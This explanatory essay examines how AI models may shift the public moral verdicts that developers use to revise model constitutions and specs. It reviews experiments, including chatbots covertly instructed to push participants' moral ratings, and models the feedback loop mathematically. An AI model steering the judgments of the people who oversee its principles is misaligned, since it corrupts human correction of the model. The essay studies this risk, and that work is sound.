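# When an AI influences the human moral judgments used to revise its principles

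## How principles are revised from human verdicts, and how the AI reaches the judges

Companies that build large AI models now write down in ordinary language how those models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that developers around the world have begun to publish similar texts. These developers have little independent guidance on how to write them.

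Many of the questions these texts cover are ethical, such as when a model should refuse a request, whether it should take a side in a political argument, and how far it should go along with a choice that may hurt the person making it. Engineers can't look up the answers, so some developers put hard cases to people outside the company, record their answers, and change the text where it fits them badly.

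This procedure assumes that the AI has not influenced the panel's answers. That was a fair assumption when hardly anyone had used a chatbot. Today panelists may have asked one for advice many times, and an AI may have written the cases they judge. Experiments show that talking with an AI can shift a person's moral judgment. Each revision may therefore carry some of the AI's earlier positions back into its principles. How much that matters depends on how strong the influence is and on what principles repeated revisions eventually produce.

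### One turn of the loop

The whole cycle is a revision loop. In an invented example of one turn, a daughter secretly reads her elderly father's email because she suspects a swindler is writing to him.

1. The developer writes principles. One of them might tell the model to support people who protect vulnerable relatives.
2. The developer trains a model on the principles and deploys it. Users ask about situations like the daughter's, and the model answers that reading the email is mostly fine. What the model says or does in a case under its current principles is the AI's position.
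3. The developer assembles hard cases, typically ones where two principles pull in different directions. An AI often writes them, since a panel may need hundreds.
4. People judge the cases. Some projects ask whether an act is right, others ask how the AI should have answered. The recorded judgment is a verdict in both.
5. The developer compares the verdicts with the AI's position and edits the principles to narrow the gap, perhaps adding that a competent adult's privacy counts even when his children worry about him.
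6. The developer retrains the model and releases it, and the collecting of cases starts again.

By the time the next panel is chosen, the public it comes from has spent months talking with the new model. Developers don't want the AI to influence the verdicts meant to shape it, but nothing in the six steps prevents this.

The best-known method for step 2, getting from a written principle to a trained model, is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first phase, a model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, this new model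 produces pairs of answers, a model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and reinforcement learning trains the new model to give answers like the preferred ones.

In both phases, an AI interprets what a principle means in a given case. He et al. object that these interpretations vary. Under a rule such as "minimize harm", a model may count only physical injury in one case and include emotional harm in the next. In a revision loop, therefore, nobody knows exactly beforehand how far an edit to the text will move the AI's position.

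### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long described a similar back-and-forth between rules and cases. Nelson Goodman wrote in 1955 that, in logic, people amend a rule if it yields an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. A person starts from considered judgments, which she makes about cases calmly, with some confidence and without a stake in the outcome, and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she gives up whichever she trusts less, and she stops when her principles and judgments agree.

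Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that fitting AI models to human values has the same structure as judging court cases. In Caputo's account, a judge begins with the rules in statutes, uses precedents to work out what those rules mean, decides the new case, and gives reasons that later judges will draw on.

Suppose someone believes in protecting vulnerable relatives but recoils at secretly reading their email. She might narrow the principle, or she might decide on reflection that her recoil was just squeamishness. Reflective equilibrium permits both moves, so a verdict that has shifted toward the AI's principles isn't corrupt for that reason alone. People sometimes ought to change their minds about a case once they see the principle at stake.

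But the revision loop divides work that Rawls assigned to one person. His reasoner holds both the principles and the judgments, and she can at least try to remember which she revised and why. In the loop, the developer edits the principles while a panel supplies the judgments, often without having read the principles. If conversations with a model the developer trained on those principles have already shifted the panel's judgments toward them, the developer can't tell the resulting agreement from independent confirmation.

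Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that fitting principles to convictions may only make a person's prejudices more consistent. The objection has more force when the same party has influenced both the principles and the convictions. Rawls's restriction to considered judgments gives little protection against this influence, because someone who discussed the daughter's case with a chatbot last week may still be calm, disinterested and sure of the answer.

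### Which projects have which parts

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, was an early attempt to let the public write the principles. According to He and colleagues, around 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a platform where participants propose statements and vote on each other's. The organizers kept statements that reached a threshold of consensus within the opinion groups that emerged, and rewrote them for training in the form "Choose the response that is more X". Some proposals directly contradicted each other. One said AI should be accepting of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another said the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion should be kept out of its training.

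The project had public principles and a way to use them in training, but people voted on general statements rather than specific cases. It also ran only once, so no later panel judged the result. ChatGPT was less than a year old for most of 2023, so the panel was probably about as free of chatbot influence as any large panel will ever be. Its members' verdicts on specific cases would therefore have been useful here, but nobody asked for them.

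Anthropic uses its constitution of January 2026 directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). The document covers the company's general models, but some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Anthropic calls the text a "living document" and sought feedback from outside experts, according to the news report *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. Anthropic therefore has written principles, a deployed model and a stated intention to revise, but it uses expert comment where a full loop would use a panel's verdicts on cases. Several Claude models also contributed to the text, so the AI takes part in drafting the principles as well as talking with the public.

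OpenAI has come closest to running every step. It began with pilots in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions these pilots as groundwork for broader public input. *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a full pass from cases to changes in the Model Spec. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four AI-written answers and explained their ranking. They did not read the Model Spec itself.

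To find out where the participants and the Spec disagreed, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers as the Spec would. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

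OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier training on human preference data, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec, and that nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals captured what they meant. An AI measured the gap between the AI's principles and the public's views, and in the automated version it also suggested how to close that gap. It could therefore influence the revision without changing any human verdict.

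The panel is also only one of several influences on the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), updates are usually prompted by public feedback, problems that staff notice during development, changes in safety policy, and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. In the 2025 exercise, proposals about rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The developer therefore determines part of the AI's position regardless of the panel's verdicts.

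The most recent published study in this line of work, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), returned to the 2025 participants' data and added a new round of rankings by 982 people. OpenAI has since reorganized the whole Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 29, 2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now asks members of the public where they disagree with the balance the new version strikes. This open invitation draws on whoever chooses to reply, so it is a less controlled method than having a recruited panel rank fixed answers.

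*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the University of Southern Denmark for national AI models, centers on repeated revision. Citizens would draft, test and refine a model's constitution over and over, with Denmark as the example. The text should be iterative, modular, justifiable (each statement traceable to a source), positional (open about who wrote it and for whom) and legitimate. Each provision would be marked "settled" if deliberation converged, "contested" if informed people in different social positions still disagree, or "underdetermined" if the matter is deliberately left to whoever deploys the model. For contested provisions, the text would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's.

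The minority wordings would help anyone trace influence later, because they preserve what people thought before a consensus formed. Beltoft and colleagues make a related point about capture, which is that the record will show if one group's positions end up in the minority in version after version. But the marks can miss a model's influence, because a contested provision returns to settled once the disagreement has dissolved, and a widely used model that moved everyone's views in the same direction would dissolve disagreements too. The simulations in the paper test a different threat, citizens who act in bad faith. In them, the process holds up when half of the citizens do so, provided that people of good intent fill three quarters of the seats on the deliberating committee. Citizens are not bad actors in that sense if they act in good faith but their views have drifted toward the model's.

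### Five routes into the verdicts

The AI can reach the judges through advice they take before judging, cases and answers written by an AI, interviews conducted by an AI, chatbots that answer in the judges' place, and everyday use long before any panel meets. The evidence for each route is uneven, and most of it shows that an AI can reach judges this way without showing how much it changes their judgments.

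Advice is the most direct way for an AI to reach the judges. A judge who finds the daughter's case hard may ask a chatbot. The Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, reported a survey of 1,110 young job seekers in which 70% had confided a worry to a generative AI and 76% of those, or a little over half of the whole sample, had acted on its advice. When they have a worry, 26% said they turn first to AI, compared with 31% for friends and 18% for family. These are self-reports from users of a recruitment service, and following advice isn't the same as changing one's moral view. Controlled experiments on moral advice can measure that change.

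The second route is the material that the judges see. In OpenAI's study, the prompts were synthetic. Hitzig and colleagues explain that a model generated different points of view on the ideal answer, then wrote answers that simulated those views. The judges could not choose a position that the model hadn't generated. OpenAI lists the choice of prompts as a limitation of the study, because that choice shaped the feedback.

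The scoring of criteria can also favor whoever supplied the initial list. After ranking the answers, each participant rated six ready-made criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add criteria of their own. Nobody saw anyone else's additions, so each addition had exactly one rater. In the fuller of the two scoring systems that Hitzig and colleagues built, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion rated by sixteen people therefore weighs twice as much as a participant's addition with the same average rating. The rule has a sensible purpose, which is to trust ratings more when more people gave them.

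It is hard to judge how badly this distorts the result. In the follow-up, the answer with the higher score won slightly more than 60% of pairwise comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and this held for newcomers who had never seen the criteria. So the criteria do reflect something that people outside the first panel care about. But a language model had rewritten the answers in that test too, so the newcomers were still choosing between options that an AI had shaped.

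Interviews are the third route. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how, in December 2025, an AI interviewer asked tens of thousands of Claude users how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. The same kind of tool then sorts the responses into themes, researchers check the interpretation, and Anthropic writes that the findings "help shape how we build Claude". The AI asks the questions, decides which remarks to follow up and drafts the summary, and all the interviewees already use it. The interviews didn't ask for verdicts on moral cases, but a developer who wanted such verdicts from 159 countries in 70 languages would find this method tempting.

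In the fourth route, a chatbot answers in place of the judge. Panel members who are paid by the task have a reason to paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. When Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants from an online research platform, 34% reported having used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. The study also found that machine-written answers are more alike and more positive than human ones, so a panel that submitted many of them would appear to agree more than it does.

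OpenAI's design asks judges to write justifications and criteria, the sort of work people hand over to a chatbot. Hitzig and colleagues cleaned their data by removing criteria that ignored the instructions, contradicted themselves, were unclear or had little to do with the prompt. Those are mostly mistakes people make when they hurry, so fluent text from a chatbot would tend to pass. If the judges use the same AI whose principles are being revised, the developer ends up checking the AI's principles against the AI's own views.

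Everyday use is the slowest way for AI to reach the judges, and the hardest to prevent. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gallup asked about advice in general, so how much of it concerned right and wrong is unknown. Still, developers will be recruiting panels from this generation over the coming decades.

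The survey also found that only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom use AI daily, compared with around 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. If a panel draws on different countries from one year to the next, its average exposure to AI will change even if nobody's habits do. Nearly half of the young Americans, Britons and Canadians had used AI no more than a few times in the past month, so a developer can still compare heavy users with people who rarely use it.

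For all five routes, it matters which AI the judge has been using. Someone who talks every day with one company's chatbot and then sits on another company's panel brings that chatbot's positions to the panel. This hardly matters for the loop if the two companies' models would answer the daughter's case alike, but if they wouldn't, the verdict shifts toward the chatbot's answer rather than that of the AI whose principles are being revised.

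### Forty and eighty

In a numerical version of the daughter's case, judges rate how permissible it is to read the father's email, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). Their own view, *s*, is the rating they would give without any influence from the AI. Here *s* is 40, so they lean against reading it. The AI's position, *a*, is 80. The verdict the developer records is *v*.

Without influence, the verdict would equal the judges' own view. The developer would see *v* = 40 and *a* = 80, and would revise the principles until the AI came down to 40. But suppose the judges have discussed such matters with the AI, and this has moved them a quarter of the way toward its view, so they now answer 50. The developer sees a gap of 30 points when the real gap is 40, and a revision that closes half of the visible gap brings the AI to 65.

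The next panel has been talking with an AI at 65, which is closer to people's original view of 40 and so pulls them less far from it. After a few more rounds, the AI's influence might fade away. But by then those same people have spent a year or more with an AI that told them 80 and then 65, and they may no longer think 40 even when they judge without it. If the loop settles, it could settle at 40 or at another number that the AI itself brought about.

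## Measuring how far AI advice moves moral verdicts

In the daughter's case, the AI moved the judges a quarter of the way from their own view to its position. This share is the influence weight, written λ (lambda):

λ = (v − s) / (a − s)

When λ is 0 the AI has no influence, and when it is 1 the judge repeats the AI's position. The figure of a quarter is invented. Real values have to come from experiments in which people judge moral cases with and without an AI's advice, or with advice that points in different directions. Psychologists have run quite a few of these since late 2022, but hardly any set out to measure λ, so estimating it from their results takes some arithmetic and assumptions.

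### An early test with trolley cases

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment run in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each. US residents then read one of the six answers and judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

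Participants approved of the sacrifice more often when the advice favored it, in both versions and under both labels. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. The experimenters assigned the advice at random, so if participants could discount its influence, the judgments they said they would have made without it should have been about the same in every group. Instead, those judgments also leaned toward the advice each group had read. This rules out the simplest safeguard for a panel, which is to ask panelists whether an AI influenced them and drop those who say yes.

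The analysis covers 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the other 59% could not correctly say both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who don't take in advice can hardly follow it, so the effect on the full sample was probably smaller.

ChatGPT gave these answers without instructions to take a side, unlike in most later experiments. But since it took both sides, its influence on a large population would partly cancel out. An AI that consistently favors one side is a greater danger to a revision loop. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that from one version to the next, ChatGPT's advice on the same two trolley cases became more utilitarian, meaning based more on an act's total results. The paper also raises the possibility that a model learns a moral leaning from its users and then strengthens it through its advice to them.

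### Chatbots with a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a fixed moral position. One reasoned from utilitarianism and the other from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong because they break a moral rule, even when they would do more good than harm. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. Each person had about 50 exchanges with the chatbot, far more than in most experiments of this kind.

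To score the answers, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski brought to moral dilemmas in 2013. A person who approves of a harmful act that saves lives may care a lot about results, or may simply not mind harm very much. To tell these apart, the method uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten incongruent ones, a harmful act prevents a greater harm, so the two theories disagree. In ten congruent ones, a similar act achieves too little to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. The method assumes that a person judges by results with probability *U*, and that when she doesn't, she rejects the act out of aversion to harm with probability *D*. That gives two equations:

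share of congruent acts rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

share of incongruent acts rejected = (1 − U) × D

*U* is the rejection rate for congruent acts minus the rejection rate for incongruent acts, and *D* is the rejection rate for incongruent acts divided by 1 − *U*. Two people who each reject half of the incongruent acts would score the same on a simple count of approved sacrifices, but their *U* and *D* can differ. If one rejects nine of the ten congruent acts, her *U* is 0.4 and her *D* is 0.83. If the other rejects five of the ten, his *U* is 0 and his *D* is 0.5.

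Each chatbot moved people toward its own moral theory, by almost the same amount. On a standardized scale with an average near zero, the deontological score of people who talked with the deontological chatbot rose from −0.23 to 0.60, and the utilitarian score of people who talked with the utilitarian chatbot rose from −0.24 to 0.60. Right after the conversations, the two groups' averages differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's d and conventionally consider anything above 0.8 large.

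Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues report "only slight decay" and conclude that people had internalized the arguments. "Slight" understates the drop in the deontological difference, which shrank by two fifths. Measured against each group's own starting point, about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Still, this is the best evidence so far that an AI's influence on moral judgment can last two weeks after the conversation.

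A second study, with 274 people in the United States, added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores (d = 0.77) and lowered utilitarian ones (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67) and barely changed deontological ones.

All participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. Through its effect on deontological scores, the deontological chatbot lowered people's willingness to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. These indirect effects on agreement ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Support fell for policies of both the left and the right, which looks more like caution about change than a political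 shift. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on support for any policy.

Lyu and colleagues got their policy result by multiplying two estimates, one of how much the chatbot raised deontological scores and one of how much lower people with high scores rated each policy. The second estimate is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the scores at random, so the policy result is uncertain. If it holds, though, a developer can't get uninfluenced verdicts just by writing fresh cases, since a conversation about one dilemma can change how a person judges quite different questions.

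### When the AI argues against the first answer

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model, then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act under hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5, so the direction of persuasion depended on the participant's first rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all eight acts again about two weeks later.

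The average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when the chatbot pushed for strictness, and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and then to 6.97 two weeks later. These averages cover the 26 people at follow-up who had received both kinds of push. Among all 47, ratings under the lenient push fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings of the control acts stayed close to 5.4 throughout. The averages are a better guide than the standardized effect sizes, because the paper gives the largest effect size as 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the text.

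The design has a problem because the first rating decided which way the chatbot pushed. Suppose someone's settled view of the manager is 5, but her ratings vary by a point or so from day to day. If she happens to answer 4, the chatbot argues for a higher rating, but her next answer would probably have been higher anyway. This effect, called regression to the mean, shifts ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's push. A steady average in the control ratings doesn't rule it out, because high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up cancel out.

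Teng and colleagues answered this by splitting the control acts the same way, into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, because right after the conversations the ratings that the chatbot had targeted had moved significantly and neither set of control ratings had.

The evidence for an effect after two weeks is weaker. By then, control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen significantly, although nobody had argued for leniency. The chatbot's effect lasted only if the targeted ratings were still further below their starting point than the control ratings were below theirs. Teng and colleagues infer lasting persuasion from the targeted ratings holding steady over the same fortnight, but the reported test compares the second rating with the third, so it doesn't settle whether the effect lasted.

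The participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and the chatbot changed these ratings much less. A small immediate effect had disappeared two weeks later, and the push for leniency never changed punishment ratings significantly. Teng and colleagues suggest that this is because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. The wording of the question may therefore matter for a panel, since AI advice might shift the judges' answers about how wrong the daughter was but not about what should happen to her.

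Assigning the direction of the advice at random keeps regression to the mean from biasing the comparison, because any drift affects both groups equally. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, did this with everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the altruistic one. In the first study, 189 people in the UK each read either selfish or altruistic advice on six dilemmas and marked on a 100-point slider what the person should do. The two groups' answers differed by 13 to 15 points, depending on whether the advice was attributed to a human or to ChatGPT. Among those who thought it came from ChatGPT, the difference was significant in only three of the six dilemmas when each was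 analyzed separately.

In a second study, 490 people judged one of two dilemmas before and after reading advice, and a gap of 24 to 29 points opened between the groups. Landes and colleagues chose those dilemmas because the advice had worked on them before, which partly explains the larger number. A third study of 663 people used only selfish advice. On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), the average fell from 25.3 to 16.9 when the advice gave sensible reasons or none. When it gave absurd reasons, people moved about 7 points toward altruism, so the influence weight can be negative.

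### Which people and which advice

Older people may be easier to sway, though the evidence is thin. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan for their verdicts on the two trolley cases, then showed them ChatGPT's argument against each verdict. About 32% of all participants reversed their verdict in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case. The shares were 39% and 41% among older adults and 23% and 32% among younger adults, but the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests reversed more often in the bridge case. The effect of age is hard to separate from that of unfamiliarity with language models, because 84% of the younger group had used one before, compared with 12% of the older group.

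These reversal rates probably overstate the argument's effect. The experimenter reminded people of their first answer, had them read the counterargument aloud and then asked again, but there was no control group that was reminded and asked again without a counterargument. Some people would have changed their answer just because someone asked twice.

Neither trust in AI nor experience with it predicted who would reverse their verdict. Low confidence in the first answer predicted reversal in the switch case, and finding the decision hard predicted it in both cases. This is a problem for revision loops because developers deliberately choose hard cases for their panels.

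Wolff (2026) got lower numbers with a less insistent procedure. In the last of four studies in his dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, 358 people in Germany decided four dilemmas, read two sentences of advice and decided again. When the advice opposed their first choice, they switched in 13.1% of cases if it was attributed to ChatGPT and in 16.7% if it was attributed to an earlier participant, a difference that was not significant. Wolff estimated that 3% to 7% of people changed their minds in the everyday dilemmas even when the advice agreed with them, so persuasion does not explain all of the switching.

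The content of the advice mattered more than its source. Advice attributed to ChatGPT that favored altruism persuaded 24.5% of the people who had chosen otherwise, while advice that favored selfishness persuaded 10.9%. Deontological advice persuaded 16.7% and utilitarian advice 7.5%. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who moved their judgments toward an AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. It gives no effect sizes, but it shows that the influence isn't limited to American and European volunteers.

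The utilitarian chatbot that Lyu and colleagues built seems to contradict this, since it moved people as far as the deontological one. The difference is likely due to format, because two sentences in favor of sacrificing someone are easy to dismiss, while 50 exchanges leave time to answer each objection. Either way, λ depends on what the AI recommends. An AI will probably move verdicts further if its position fits widely shared norms than if it goes against them.

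### Advice from people

Friends, teachers and priests also change people's moral judgments, and nobody treats their influence as a defect in a panel. Krügel and colleagues, Landes and colleagues, and Wolff all found little or no difference in how much advice moved people when it was labelled as a human's rather than an AI's. But in the first two of these experiments, an AI had also written the "human" advice, so they show that labelling advice as an AI's doesn't protect people from its influence, not how well a human adviser would have argued.

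In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a real human adviser in command exercises for three months. They then used a five-point scale to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After a written recommendation to minimize total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of adviser.

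All the cadets then received the opposite recommendation, to protect civilians. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, including 16 who returned to their original answer. Evidently, a shift that follows a single message can be easy to reverse, and the most recent adviser has an advantage.

People's stated distrust of AI does little to reduce its influence. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four experiments in which 2,604 people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants in the 12-country study also said they trusted AI advisers less, but their judgments still moved toward the AI's advice.

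Some evidence points the other way. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) asked people to guess whether a human or an AI had written a justification for a moral choice and to say whether they agreed with it. People agreed less with judgments they believed were an AI's, whether or not an AI had written them. Since participants were guessing the source, they may have attributed judgments to an AI because they disliked them. They also guessed correctly less than 75% of the time, so even a real prejudice against AI would often be applied to the wrong judgments.

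An AI can do more harm to a revision loop than human advisers, even if each conversation has the same influence. Suppose λ is 0.25, the panelists' own view is 40, and half of them consult a friend who thinks 20 while the other half consult a friend who thinks 60. Their verdicts will be 35 and 45, so the panel's average is still 40. If they all consult the same AI instead, and its position is 80, the average is 50. Human advisers disagree with one another, so much of their influence cancels out in the average, but a single model's influence remains to the extent that it gives everyone the same answer.

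### From published results to an influence weight

An experiment that records judgments before and after advice gives λ directly, if one takes the first judgment as *s*, the second as *v* and can say what the AI's position was. When two groups receive opposite advice, their own views drop out of the calculation. With positions a₁ and a₂, each group's verdict is (1 − λ)s plus λ times the position it heard, so

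v₁ − v₂ = λ(a₁ − a₂)

A 14-point gap between groups that heard arguments for opposite ends of a 100-point scale therefore means a λ of 0.14. For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent of λ is the share of people who adopt the AI's answer after first giving the opposite one. The table assumes that the AI argued for an endpoint of the scale.

| Experiment | Change in verdicts | AI's position | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
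| Landes and colleagues, first study | gap of 13–15 points | −50 and 50 | 0.13–0.15 |
| Landes and colleagues, second study | gap of 24–29 points | −50 and 50 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Landes and colleagues, third study | 25.3 to 16.9 | −50 | 0.11 |
| Teng and colleagues, stricter | 3.19 to 4.44 | 9 | 0.22 |
| Teng and colleagues, more lenient | 7.49 to 7.10 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Wolff, advice under ChatGPT's name | 13% switched | opposite answer | 0.13 |
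| Tamura and colleagues | 32–37% reversed | opposite answer | 0.32–0.37 |

The large effects that Lyu and colleagues found can't go into this table because they are reported as Cohen's d. That measure gives the size of a shift in standard deviations, but calculating λ also requires knowing how far away the AI's position was on the same scale.

The first row deserves the most weight, because the direction of the advice was random and the dilemmas hadn't been selected for their susceptibility to advice. Still, sampling error alone means the 13-point gap could be from about 5 to 21 points, or a λ of about 0.05 to 0.21. For one piece of advice read just before judging, 0.1 to 0.2 seems a reasonable working figure, which makes the quarter in the daughter's case a little high for a single conversation.

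The assumption about the AI's position is the weakest. The instructions to the chatbot in Hong Kong called for small adjustments, so it may never have argued that the manager's act was as immoral as an act can be. If its real position was 7 instead of 9, the same movement from 3.19 to 4.44 gives a λ of 0.33. Placing the AI at the end of the scale gives the smallest possible λ for that movement because it maximizes the distance between the AI's position and the starting verdict.

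An average also doesn't show how the influence is distributed across people. A λ of 0.13 could mean that everyone moves a little toward the AI's answer, or that 13% of people adopt it outright and the rest ignore it. The distinction matters to a developer who goes by majority vote, though not to one who averages ratings. In a closely divided panel, a few people adopting the AI's answer can reverse the result, while small shifts by everyone may not change any votes.

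None of these experiments repeated the advice on one subject over months, as everyday use does. If each conversation closes the same share λ of the remaining distance to the AI's position and people forget nothing, the total influence after *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.14, five conversations would move a person 53% of the way. Forgetting limits this total. If a person discusses the subject with the AI every two weeks and keeps three quarters of the accumulated shift in between, roughly what Lyu and colleagues observed, the shift levels off at about 39% just after each conversation and 30% just before the next. Both calculations rest on guesses, since a tenth conversation may do far less than the first and nobody knows how the forgetting continues after two weeks. They do suggest that the AI's influence weight for a regular user could be two or three times what a single session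 would show.

Other differences lower the number. In most of these experiments, people judged a case minutes after reading advice about it, while a panelist may have discussed a vaguely similar case with the AI months earlier, or never. If only half of a panel has discussed such matters with the AI, the panel's average weight is half the average among those who have.

The AI in most of these experiments also had instructions to argue for one side. An ordinary assistant asked about the father's email might present the cases for privacy and for protection and leave the choice to the daughter. Such an answer would move people toward the middle of the scale, or in no consistent direction. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT is the only assistant here whose uninstructed answers researchers tested on people. Several of the later experiments used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models may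 argue better, or may more often decline to take a side, so a developer can't assume these weights hold for its own model.

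## Checking whether the loop settles at all

The influence weight describes only one round of a revision loop. Over many rounds, the principles might settle, swing back and forth between two versions, or drift to one end of the scale.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this problem, in which deploying a model changes the data its developer later uses to retrain it. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The theory applies to the revision loop with little change.

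The worry dates back to at least 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast changes what people do and so defeats the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the original paper, retell the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. The answer can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve crosses the square without a break, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true even after it is published.

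The graph for the daughter's case shows the AI's position on the horizontal axis and the panel's average verdict on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100. Where the curve meets the diagonal, the AI's position equals the average verdict of people who have been talking with that AI. If the average verdict changes continuously with the AI's position, the curve meets the diagonal at least once, so there is at least one position where the loop could settle. This doesn't guarantee that repeated revision will reach it.

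### The terms of the theory

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model and z for one observation. Here, θ is the principles and the AI trained on them, and z is a case together with a verdict on it.

| Term | Definition | In the revision loop |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution map, D(θ) | The data that arise once θ is deployed | The cases and verdicts a panel supplies while the public uses an AI with principles θ |
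| Loss, ℓ(z; θ) | The error of θ on one observation | The misfit between the AI's position and one verdict, such as (v − a)² |
| Performative risk, PR(θ) | The average loss of θ on D(θ) | The average misfit with verdicts that this same AI has influenced |
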